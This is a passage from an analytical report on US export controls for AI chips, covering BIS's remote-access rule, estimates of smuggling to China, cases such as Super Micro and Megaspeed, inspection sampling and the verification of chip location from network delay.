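| Rentals to restricted companies of up to 12,000,000 TPP | Data centre | Data centre | No routine report |
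| Rentals to restricted companies above 12,000,000 TPP | Data centre | Data centre and supplier | When either applies for a licence |
| Computing power used only for recommender systems | Supplier | Supplier | In a required filing |
| New chips for American-owned companies in the five countries | Supplier | Supplier | Every month |

BIS will therefore receive some information about unusually large rentals to restricted companies, but no general list of who rents AI chips. The monthly reports cover sales of hardware, and a data centre's customers may change many times after the sale. A European or American developer could rent 50,000 H100s in Malaysia without appearing in any rental records BIS receives under section 744.24. A regulator concerned with powerful models, whoever builds them, would need to know about that rental more than about most rentals by Chinese companies.

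A data centre may not fully answer a supplier's questions, because it regards its customer list as a trade secret or because local privacy law prevents it from sharing names. If it can't or won't provide enough information to verify compliance, the supplier must treat this as a red flag. Unless the supplier can resolve the doubt another way, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about a restricted use, and the supplier will need a licence. This could stop or delay the sale, which gives a growing data centre a strong reason to answer. A data centre that already has all the chips it wants has less reason to answer, though it still breaks the rule if it rents too much computing power to restricted companies without a licence.

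These reporting requirements work only if the answers are true. The supplier learns about customers from the data centre, which learns about them from the customers themselves, and each company wants the sale to go through. An investigator could check the declared customers against invoices, network records and the names of the people who log in, but the rule doesn't give BIS a routine way to do this at foreign data centres.

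### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In guidance that WilmerHale quotes, BIS reasoned that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

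In October 2023 BIS wrote that it was concerned China could use rented computing power to undermine the chip controls, and that it was still considering how to respond. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) concludes from this that the controls didn't cover renting at the time. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, then addressed renting indirectly by controlling exports of the weights of certain advanced models. It presumed that some cloud services for Chinese customers would lead to an illegal export of those weights.

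The only measure left was a warning that BIS gave suppliers in May 2025. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS said that supplying chips to cloud companies that train models for Chinese firms was a red flag, because the chips might be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained a model capable of supporting such uses could end up on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it.

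BIS now calls section 744.24 "a logical extension of existing controls" on chips in the text of the rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and says in its announcement that it is aligning the rules on remote access with those on physical shipments. Its legal argument is based on the hardware, because the licence requirement applies to sending chips to a data centre for a particular use, or to changing that use afterwards. Since a change of end use already counts as a transfer, BIS can argue that a new rental is a transfer even if the chips stay where they are.

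Lawyers who advise the industry doubt that this is enough. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law, and concludes that BIS's authority for some parts of the rule is unclear. It also notes that BIS hasn't identified which prohibition the licences for existing data centres would lift. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable. National Law Review is scathing about BIS's position that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, even though many companies thought they were complying with the rules.

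WilmerHale considers the threshold low, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both the threshold and how BIS adds up linked sites. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force.

BIS's case seems strongest for new shipments. Export agencies have long refused licences because of what a recipient planned to do with the goods, and whom a data centre will serve is a similar question. The case is weaker for chips already installed, because BIS has to treat a new cloud contract as a new use of the hardware after saying for years that the contract was only a service. The claim that the older control has covered primary remote users since 2023 is the hardest to defend, because BIS published that control in the same month it said it was still considering what to do about rented computing power.

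Companies may also struggle to get a quick ruling from a court, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from much of the usual judicial review of agency decisions. A company could still raise the issue in its defence if BIS tried to penalise it. Until then, a cautious company will probably comply, while a data centre with no American business and no need for more chips might risk not complying.

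### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress could settle much of the dispute by explicitly giving BIS the authority. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill mainly about chip sales to China, also contains provisions against remote access. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a revised version would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland), however, says the sales ban would last at least 18 months. It adds that the remote-access provisions are aimed at Chinese AI companies using data centres overseas. Neither source gives a threshold for remote access.

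By 4 December 2026 the leaders of both chambers and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, according to people who spoke to Eastland. The provisions were not yet law, but they had a good chance of becoming law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

A ban would be stricter than section 744.24, which lets restricted companies rent up to the threshold and apply for more. It could also reduce what BIS learns, because data centres have to describe the customer and the amount of computing power when they apply for a licence, and they would have no reason to apply for one that BIS could never grant. BIS would also have to look for rentals much smaller than 758 H100s to enforce a complete ban.

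### Malaysia's disclosure plan

In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The government could then compare the two figures. Based on Sastry and colleagues' estimate of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, the neocloud with 4,000 should need about five megawatts for its servers, plus some for cooling and networking. If it reported importing 4,000 chips but used only two megawatts, officials could ask whether the rest were idle, still in boxes or no longer there.

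This comparison would be rough, because a data centre may also run ordinary servers, and idle chips use less electricity than busy ones. It would still give Malaysia current information about chips that BIS mostly learns about only when a company buys them. If data centres also have to declare past imports, the comparison would also cover chips that arrived before BIS's monthly reports began.

Neither figure would identify the customers. The Malaysian government could learn that the neocloud had 4,000 H100s running at full power without finding out that a Chinese subsidiary was renting 1,000 of them. To find that out, Malaysia would have to add a question about large customers, or BIS would have to combine the Malaysian figures with the licence applications it receives. Malaysia has reason to cooperate. Legal 500 reports that BIS takes cooperation into account in licensing and has threatened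 countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under the export rules.

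## How chips go missing and how the losses come to light

Smuggling tests the records described so far. When chips reach a forbidden buyer, someone has usually named a different buyer or destination on an official form. Public cases show which of these statements were false and how long it took anyone to notice. Nearly all of these cases involve Nvidia chips sent to China.

### How many chips reach China illegally

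Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from court cases, news reports and online advertisements. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives their 90% interval as 20,000 to 800,000.

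Grunewald and Fist got most of their estimate by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists had found about 70 sellers advertising banned chips, so Grunewald and Fist assumed between 38 and 150, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. Typical values are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips a year each, or roughly 118,000 chips in total. The result depends heavily on a few large sellers. News reports suggested an average of about 200 chips a year per seller, which would give a total of 15,000, but they also described single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips.

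Grunewald and Fist also considered a route in which smugglers set up real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia, buy tens of thousands of chips, and send many of them on to China. They thought there was only about a 20% chance that smugglers were using this route on a large scale in 2024. The two largest cases alleged since then both involve a Southeast Asian company that bought servers in bulk, so this estimate may have been too low.

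Two later estimates extend to the end of 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Up to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI combined two calculations. In the first, it listed public allegations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents, reduced the total because some allegations may be false or some chips may not have arrived, and then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about 25% of smuggling is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for a range of 10% to 80%. A 25% detection rate multiplies the known cases by four, and a 10% rate by ten. The second calculation counted sellers in China,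 much as Grunewald and Fist had done.

The three estimates broadly agree, but they share some inputs, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used their range for the number of sellers. Epoch AI's list of allegations also depends mostly on two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents. If Megaspeed kept all its chips, the total would fall by 111,000 H100-equivalents.

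Customs statistics provide more independent evidence. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling the banned chips is legal within China, so importers there have less reason to hide them than exporters in Malaysia do. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. But two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, and some of the servers may not have contained AI chips.

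Nvidia plays down the problem, arguing that smuggling schemes are often short-lived because diverted servers get no official support or software updates (Jacobs, *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*). The lack of support doesn't seem to have deterred many buyers, since Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025.

Even if Epoch AI is right, a chip maker could truthfully call the diversion it knows about insignificant. Epoch AI's median estimate is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, though roughly a third of China's, and the company may know about very little of it. Grunewald and Fist argue that American law gives chip companies little reason to find out who ends up with their products. Exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, so a company that does the minimum checks and learns nothing is fairly safe.

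### Chips bought inside the United States

In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida charged two American citizens and two Chinese nationals with conspiring to export Nvidia chips illegally to China, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The alleged route ran through Malaysia and Thailand. Epoch AI lists this as the Janford Realtor case and counts 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in it, with about as much computing power as 126 H100s.

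This is a very small case, but it shows a gap in the export records. All four defendants lived in the United States. A sale to an American buyer at an American address isn't an export, so the seller doesn't apply for a licence or file an export declaration. Whoever later ships the chips abroad files the first export papers, and a smuggler can put a false destination on those papers.

Prosecutors have brought similar cases since. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an alleged attempt to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company and ship them through Thailand. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that prosecutors charged a California man in October 2026 with sending $300 million of AI servers to China.

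These are accusations, and a conspiracy charge doesn't establish that any chips arrived. The evidence is firmer in the Hao Global case, where Epoch AI's figure of 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China comes from a plea deal. Those chips account for less than 1% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list.

### The Super Micro case

The largest case concerns the American server maker Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, its Taiwan sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the end user, but that many of the servers went on to China in unmarked boxes.

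The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought. The indictment specifically alleges that servers worth at least $510 million reached China, all within a few weeks in April and May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. If the servers sent in those weeks had the same mix of chips as the rest, they held about 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days.

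The main false record was the end-user statement. Prosecutors say the defendants and the buyer's executives prepared false documents to get the orders past Super Micro's compliance staff. When Super Micro audited the buyer in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working copies of the servers. One auditor never saw the copies in person. Sun sent him photographs and videos while he was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that the buyer had paid for, according to *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* (Scannell, 2026).

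The conspirators allegedly reused some of the copies when the Commerce Department came to inspect. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker putting serial-number labels on the copies and their boxes. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates this to December 2025 and says Sun is accused of making false statements to the Commerce officer.

The trick had been reported eight months before Super Micro's audit. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites a December 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news site, which found that when smugglers learned an inspection was coming, they copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China.

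The scheme began around October 2023, almost two and a half years before the charges became public. Officials were suspicious earlier, and Epoch AI notes that BIS had placed a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the buyer long before the indictment. It is less clear what first drew BIS's attention.

On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Constantin reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty, that Chang has not appeared in court, and that Sun will be sentenced in September 2027. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme. Sun's plea is strong evidence that there was a conspiracy, but it doesn't prove that Liaw took part or show how many of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

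### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, mainly from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that it grew out of the offshore unit of a Chinese gaming and cloud company in 2023. Some of its chips are suspected to have gone on to China, but Megaspeed denies this and no court has ruled on it.

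The most specific evidence is in press reports, quoted by Epoch AI, that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed servers holding only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but some could also have been in transit, in storage or at sites Nvidia hadn't visited. Epoch AI considers it possible that none were diverted.

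Spot checks against a list of serial numbers would help settle the question. If 50,000 of 136,000 chips were missing, a random sample of seven would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Customs records may also fail to show where chips went. The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026) reports that, according to the Singapore authorities, servers declared for Malaysia may have gone elsewhere. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, needed no permit to import chips, and Malaysia has required a permit to re-export them only since July 2025. Investigators would have no permit records for chips that left before then.

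American officials became suspicious of Megaspeed in 2024 while monitoring for possible diversion, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents and Singapore police inspected the company. The public learned of the case only in October 2025, from an investigation by *The New York Times*. More than a year after the inspection, officials had not resolved the case.

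Megaspeed may have kept getting Nvidia chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* cites reports that Megaspeed bought $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026, eight months after Nvidia's ban. If those dates are right, either earlier orders were still arriving or other companies were still selling to Megaspeed.

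Megaspeed says that inspections by Nvidia and by American and Malaysian officials found no wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs but has not said how many it owns. Malaysian officials have given different accounts of what they know. The trade minister said on 10 November 2026 that his ministry had too little evidence to investigate Speedmatrix, but within days the ministry said it had never cleared the company and was checking with customs whether chips had left the country. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the prime minister said there was no evidence that chips had left.

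In late November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, so the company needs a licence for American exports and will probably be refused. The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* reports that Singapore is still investigating whether the company broke its laws. Singaporean police questioned Megaspeed's former chief executive but released her because they found no basis for prosecution. Blacklisting cuts a company off from new chips, but it does not prove that the company diverted any or show where its existing chips are.

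In another case, Tom's Hardware reports that prosecutors in Singapore have charged five people and six companies in connection with servers bought by Aperia International. The latest charges concern 917 servers, or about 7,300 chips if each held eight, that were sold between May 2024 and February 2025. Those charges came 21 months after the last sale.

### Paying people to report smuggling

A large smuggling scheme can't work without many people knowing about it, and a reward could persuade one of them to report it. In the Super Micro case, those who knew allegedly included executives at the buyer, several brokers and the staff who repacked the servers.

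The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay people who report export violations 10% to 30% of the resulting fines and require the government to investigate their reports. It will become law only if the House passes the same text and the president signs it. Grunewald and Fist recommended such a programme, modelled on one at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The SEC has paid informants $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies that their tips led to penalties of $7 billion to $22 billion.

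Grunewald and Fist think that several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to a penalty of more than $200 million. An informant would receive $20 million to $60 million of a $200 million fine, enough to make up for losing a career in the business. But the reward depends on the government collecting the fine, and a shell company in Malaysia may have no money that American authorities can reach. An informant inside China would also take a serious personal risk. The best-placed informants are probably employees of American server makers and of cloud companies that want to keep doing business with the United States.

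Tips are useful because they don't depend on honest record-keeping. The duty to investigate matters too, although it would give BIS more work without necessarily adding staff.

### What better records could catch

Officials could have caught some of this by comparing existing records. According to the indictment, Super Micro's customer couldn't store or use the number of servers it was buying. Even if they were all H100s, 80,000 chips would need about 100 megawatts, and the many newer chips in these orders would need more. Checking the customer's electricity contract could have exposed the problem. Grunewald and Fist suggest other signs of a front company, including few maintenance requests and few cloud customers.

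Customs agencies could also compare each shipment's export declaration with the import record in the next country. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certifying chip distributors, requiring them to use approved shipping companies, and replacing paper waybills with digital ones that are harder to forge. These measures would make it harder to divert chips on their way to the first buyer, but would do less to stop a buyer who accepts the delivery and then hires another shipper to send the chips on.

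Grunewald and Fist drafted a rule to cover later moves. The owner would report to BIS whenever more than 100 AI servers changed hands or moved to another building within three months. The report would list each serial number and the new owner and address. Unlike BIS's monthly reports, it would include moves between buildings of the same company. But an owner could move 100 servers every three months without reporting them. At eight H100s per server, that is 3,200 chips a year, slightly more than a 100-day training run of 10^25 operations requires.

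A smuggler would not file the report, but the rule would still help investigators. They would know who last held the missing chips and could punish that company for failing to report the move, even if they never found out where the chips went.

| What went wrong | Example | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer ordered more servers than it could run | Super Micro (alleged) | Comparing orders with electricity and space |
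| Import and export figures didn't match | Malaysia's server trade with China | Comparing customs records for each shipment |
| An American buyer exported the chips | November 2025 indictment (alleged) | A registry that includes domestic sales |
| Copies carried real serial numbers | Super Micro (alleged) | A test of the chip itself |
| Real chips left after an inspection | An order of 2,400 H100s | Repeated tests of the chip itself |

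In the last example, reported by The Information and retold by Grunewald and Fist, a broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre for 2,400 H100s in case Nvidia came to inspect them, then shipped the chips to China some weeks later. Any inspector who visited in those weeks would have found the right number of real chips at the right address, with the right serial numbers.

Paperwork can't solve these last two problems. A non-working copy can carry any label but can't perform a calculation, so an inspector could expose it by choosing a few servers at random and having them switched on. That wouldn't have helped with the 2,400 H100s, which were real and may well have worked. Someone would have had to test them again after they had supposedly been installed, and keep testing them for years. BIS can't send people to every data centre that often, so the test would have to work remotely.

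## Checking that a chip is where its owner says

Officials have three ways to check where chips are after delivery. They can ask the owner for a signed statement, send an inspector to count and identify the chips, or have trusted servers exchange timed messages with each chip over the internet. The 2,400 H100s in Malaysia could have passed an inspection, but timed messages might have revealed the problem some weeks later, when the chips stopped responding or responded too slowly.

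Asher Brass and Onni Aarne set out a design for the timed exchange in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, have since compared the available methods. According to CSET's *export controls*, they found that timed messages and physical inspections are the two best, and that timed messages are the more cost-effective. They concluded that the most effective system would probably use timed messages supplemented by a few inspections.

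| Method | What it proves | Cost | What it needs | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's signed statement | What the owner claimed on a certain date | Some staff time | An owner within reach of the law | Other evidence contradicts it |
| Inspection | The chips examined were in the building that day | Staff and travel for every visit | Entry to the site, usually the host government's consent, and a list of chips | A chip is missing, doesn't work or has the wrong identity |
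| Timed exchange | A device with the chip's secret key was within a certain distance of a server | Under $1 million for several years, by IAPS's estimate | Software on the chip, an internet connection and a network of servers | A late reply, a false signature or no reply |

### What an owner's statement is worth

A useful statement would list every chip's serial number and the building it is in, and a named manager would sign it. This costs little and gives inspectors a specific claim to test. It also makes someone responsible if the claim is false, and proving that a statement is false is easier than proving who moved each server. But a shell company with no assets may not care about penalties, and inspectors can't tell from the statement alone that anything is wrong.

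Having the chip report its own position by GPS would not help much. GPS can be accurate to about three metres, but the metal in a data centre can block the satellite signals, and ordinary GPS signals are unencrypted, which makes them easier to fake. IAPS describes a device costing about $200 that imitates them. Researchers at the University of Texas used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything. A chip's internet address is also easy to disguise. Brass and Aarne think such methods may be good enough for companies that are very afraid of being caught, but few smugglers are that afraid.

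### What an inspector can establish

An inspector can check the chips in a building against a list and switch some of them on to rule out non-working copies. For a stronger test of identity, the inspector can give a chip a random number to sign with its secret key.

The main constraint is staff. *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push* reports a congresswoman's statement at a hearing that BIS had only 11 export control officers making such checks overseas. If each officer visited one site a week for 50 weeks, they would make 550 visits a year. Those visits would have to cover all controlled goods, not only AI chips. David Peters, the head of export enforcement, told the hearing that new funding would pay for more officers.

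Host governments can also delay visits. Lawmakers at the hearing asked about delays to checks in China, and Peters said he had not yet seen evidence of requests being blocked for long periods. Even a few weeks' notice could give an owner time to borrow chips or bring back the missing ones.

Staff could instead accompany the chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes employees who watched a production run and then followed the sealed crates to their destination. The article calls this practice expensive and open to abuse. The escort would end at delivery, so it couldn't have prevented the later move of the 2,400 H100s.

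### How many chips to inspect

An inspector can check a random sample of chips rather than every one, but has to decide how large a loss would be unacceptable. If 1% of a data centre's 10,000 registered chips are missing, checking about 300 at random, as in the registry's spot checks, gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

If only 0.1% of the chips are gone, the inspector has to check about 2,600. Each of the ten missing chips then has a 74% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all ten escape is about 0.74^10, or 5%. (The calculation used earlier for very large stocks would give about 3,000. The number is lower here because the inspector doesn't check any chip twice, which matters when the sample is a quarter of the total.)

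| Chips missing from 10,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | about 30 | about 45 |
| 100 (1%) | about 300 | about 450 |
| 10 (0.1%) | about 2,600 | about 3,700 |
| 1 (0.01%) | 9,500 | 9,900 |

A sample of 300 chips with none missing is good evidence that the site has lost fewer than 100, but it can't show that the site has lost none. This evidence may be enough for AI governance. If the site had lost 758 H100s, which together make up 12,000,000 TPP, about 40 checks would probably find at least one missing chip.

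A smuggler could instead take a few chips from each of many sites. Suppose 30 data centres with 10,000 chips each have all lost 1% of their chips. The total loss is 3,000 chips, slightly more than a 100-day training run of 10^25 operations requires. Checking ten random chips at each site, or 300 altogether, would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Officials who care only about the total loss can therefore check a few chips at each of many sites. But travel is probably the largest expense, so an inspector who has already reached a site might as well check more than ten.

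How the inspector draws the sample also matters, because chips usually come in servers of eight and a smuggler will probably take whole servers. The 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 servers. If 13 servers are missing and the inspector picks 38 servers and checks all eight chips in each, those 304 checks have only about a one-in-three chance of finding a gap. Drawing 300 chips individually would restore the 95% chance because it would send the inspector to about 270 different servers, though that would take more walking.

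The inspector should choose the chips after arriving, so that the owner can't prepare only those chips. If one company has several sites close together, inspectors should visit them at the same time or seal the chips they have checked, so that the company can't show them the same chips twice. The test also has to be reliable, because if it catches only half of the substitutes, the inspector needs about 600 checks instead of 300 to detect a 1% loss.

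### How the timed exchange works

A timed exchange can test every connected chip each day without anyone visiting. Each chip needs its own secret key, which it uses to sign messages. The verifier holds a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't create one. The exchange then has four steps:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and records the time.
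2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The server records when the reply arrives and uses the public key to check the signature.
4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

The number has to be new each time, because otherwise someone could record an old reply and play it back from another place. The server can do all the timing, so the chip doesn't need an accurate clock.

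Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so:

Maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore in 4 milliseconds, it can be at most 400 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from Singapore, but not in mainland China. The chip is probably much closer than that limit, because signing takes time, network equipment adds delay, and cables rarely run straight. In one example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 kilometres, though the cities are only about 7,500 kilometres apart.

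Brass and Aarne illustrate the method with real network timings between cities. A Japanese company says its chip is in Tokyo, and the nearest server is in Osaka. If the company is telling the truth, a message between the server and the chip takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 933 kilometres of Osaka and can't be in China. If the company has resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the message takes 24.24 milliseconds each way, so the chip could be up to 4,848 kilometres from Osaka, a range that includes much of China.

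The second result doesn't prove that the chip is in China, since a chip in Tokyo with a very poor connection could produce the same delay. Long delays are weak evidence of distance. In the timings that Brass and Aarne used, a round trip took about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul. A short delay is much stronger evidence of location, because only a nearby chip can produce one.

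### Why added delay doesn't help

An owner can delay a reply by holding it back or sending it on a longer route, which raises the maximum distance and makes the chip look farther away. To make the chip look nearer than it really is, the owner would have to send the reply faster than light.

Officials can use this by setting a deadline for the chip's reply. Qingdao in China is about 600 kilometres from Seoul, so a chip that answers a server in Seoul in less than 6 milliseconds can't be in Qingdao. Adding delay can't help an owner pass the test, because it makes the chip seem farther away. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 kilometres from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so the deadline there would be 1 millisecond. Ordinary network delays might make even a chip across town from the server miss that deadline, so officials would need a server in or very near the data centre.

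The 200-kilometre figure assumes that the signal travels through ordinary fibre. Radio and laser links can approach the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. To allow for them, officials would have to read a 4-millisecond reply from Singapore as a distance of up to 600 kilometres instead of 400. Based on some experiments with real timings, IAPS expects that honest chips might fail this stricter test more than half the time. Smugglers would need a lot of effort to use a faster link, and switching between fibre and radio or laser equipment adds delay, so the fibre figure seems a reasonable starting point for catching them.

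Private fibre is a more practical way to cheat, but it works only against some versions of the test. Brass and Aarne estimate that leasing a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Such a line avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet, so a chip could appear closer than it is if officials assume normal internet delays. It can't defeat a test that uses the speed of light in fibre to set the distance limit, because the signal still travels through fibre. Officials who set shorter limits by assuming typical internet delays therefore get more precise results but lose some of this protection.

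### Why several servers narrow the area

One server can place a chip only within a circle. If a second server receives a reply, the chip must be inside both circles, and the area where they overlap is usually smaller than either. Suppose the chip answers the Singapore server in 4 milliseconds and a server in Kuala Lumpur in 2. It is then within 400 kilometres of Singapore and 200 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur. The reply to Kuala Lumpur rules out Singapore, and the reply to Singapore rules out places north of Kuala Lumpur that are more than 400 kilometres from Singapore.

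Each circle shows only the greatest possible distance, so adding delay can enlarge the overlap but can't remove the chip's true position from it. Some systems also use the delays to estimate the chip's most likely position, and a smuggler can shift that estimate by delaying replies to some servers more than others. IAPS cites experiments by Gill and colleagues (2010) in which added delays moved an estimated position by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74% chance of escaping detection. It also cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the servers could shift the estimate by about 700 kilometres. Officials enforcing export controls can avoid much of this problem by asking whether the chip could be in a forbidden country instead of where it probably is.

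Accuracy depends heavily on how close the servers are to the chip. Brass and Aarne report that some research systems achieved a median error below 10 kilometres with excellent server coverage. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which draws on an article in IEEE Spectrum, cites a more cautious figure from CSET's analysis, about 20 kilometres even in the best conditions. That distance adds only a fifth of a millisecond to a round trip, a difference that a small router delay could easily hide. The method can show that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China, but it may not distinguish two data centres in the same region.

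A change in a chip's delay can also be a warning. If a chip has responded in 3 milliseconds for months and then starts taking 9, the owner may have moved it, or a network company may have changed the route. Officials wouldn't know which, but they could ask the owner and check whether the delays of other chips in the same building also changed.

### What it would cost

Brass and Aarne estimate that several dozen servers at most would cover the world well enough to enforce export controls. North America would need only a few, because it is far from China and most of Russia's data centres. Parts of East Asia and Eastern Europe would need one for each large city or small region. Each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those prices, 40 servers would cost $300,000 to $900,000 over three years, and 500 servers would cost about $1 million to $3.3 million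 a year to run.

These figures leave out work by chip makers and data centres, as well as the cost of staff to investigate failures, which could easily exceed the cost of the servers. IAPS expects the chip makers' work to be modest, because existing Nvidia and AMD chips have security components that could probably support the exchange after a firmware update (a change to the software built into the chip).

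Companies already use related methods. Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google tracks the location of its own AI chips for security. Nvidia has privately demonstrated an optional service that estimates location from delays, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) also mentions demonstrations of delay-based checks on H100s. These demonstrations are good evidence that the exchange works on current hardware, but finding out how well it resists an owner who wants to cheat would take a test in which someone actively tries to defeat it.

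The exchange could also make owners' statements more reliable. According to El Español, Lucid Computing is developing digital certificates that record where a chip was at a given time. Its customers could give these to a regulator instead of a manager's unsupported word. The company also wants the certificates to show how it verified the chip's identity and who has access to the chip.

### If someone copies the key

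A timed exchange measures the distance to whatever device signs the challenge. If a smuggler sends a chip to China and forwards the server's messages there, the extra distance makes the replies late. But if the smuggler extracts the chip's secret key, an ordinary computer in Singapore can use it to send fast replies with valid signatures while the chip is somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart call protecting this key the main security problem for remote location checks.

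How serious this is depends on who is trying to cheat. A smuggling company has to extract keys from many chips and keep its false replies consistent for years, and one mistake could expose it. Brass and Aarne think an imperfect system would deter many such companies, and compare it to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through. A government with skilled engineers and physical possession of the chips is a much harder opponent, especially if it doesn't mind being caught. The method is therefore closer to ready for export enforcement than for a treaty between rival states.

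Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering rather than prevent it absolutely, and compares this standard with the IAEA's. For example, a chip's case could show damage if someone opened it to reach the key. That would work only if an inspector eventually examined the chip, which is one reason to keep some inspections even where every chip responds on time.

### What silence means

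A chip can't reply if it is broken, switched off, in a warehouse or disconnected from the internet. The server can't distinguish these cases from one in which a smuggler has disconnected and moved the chip.

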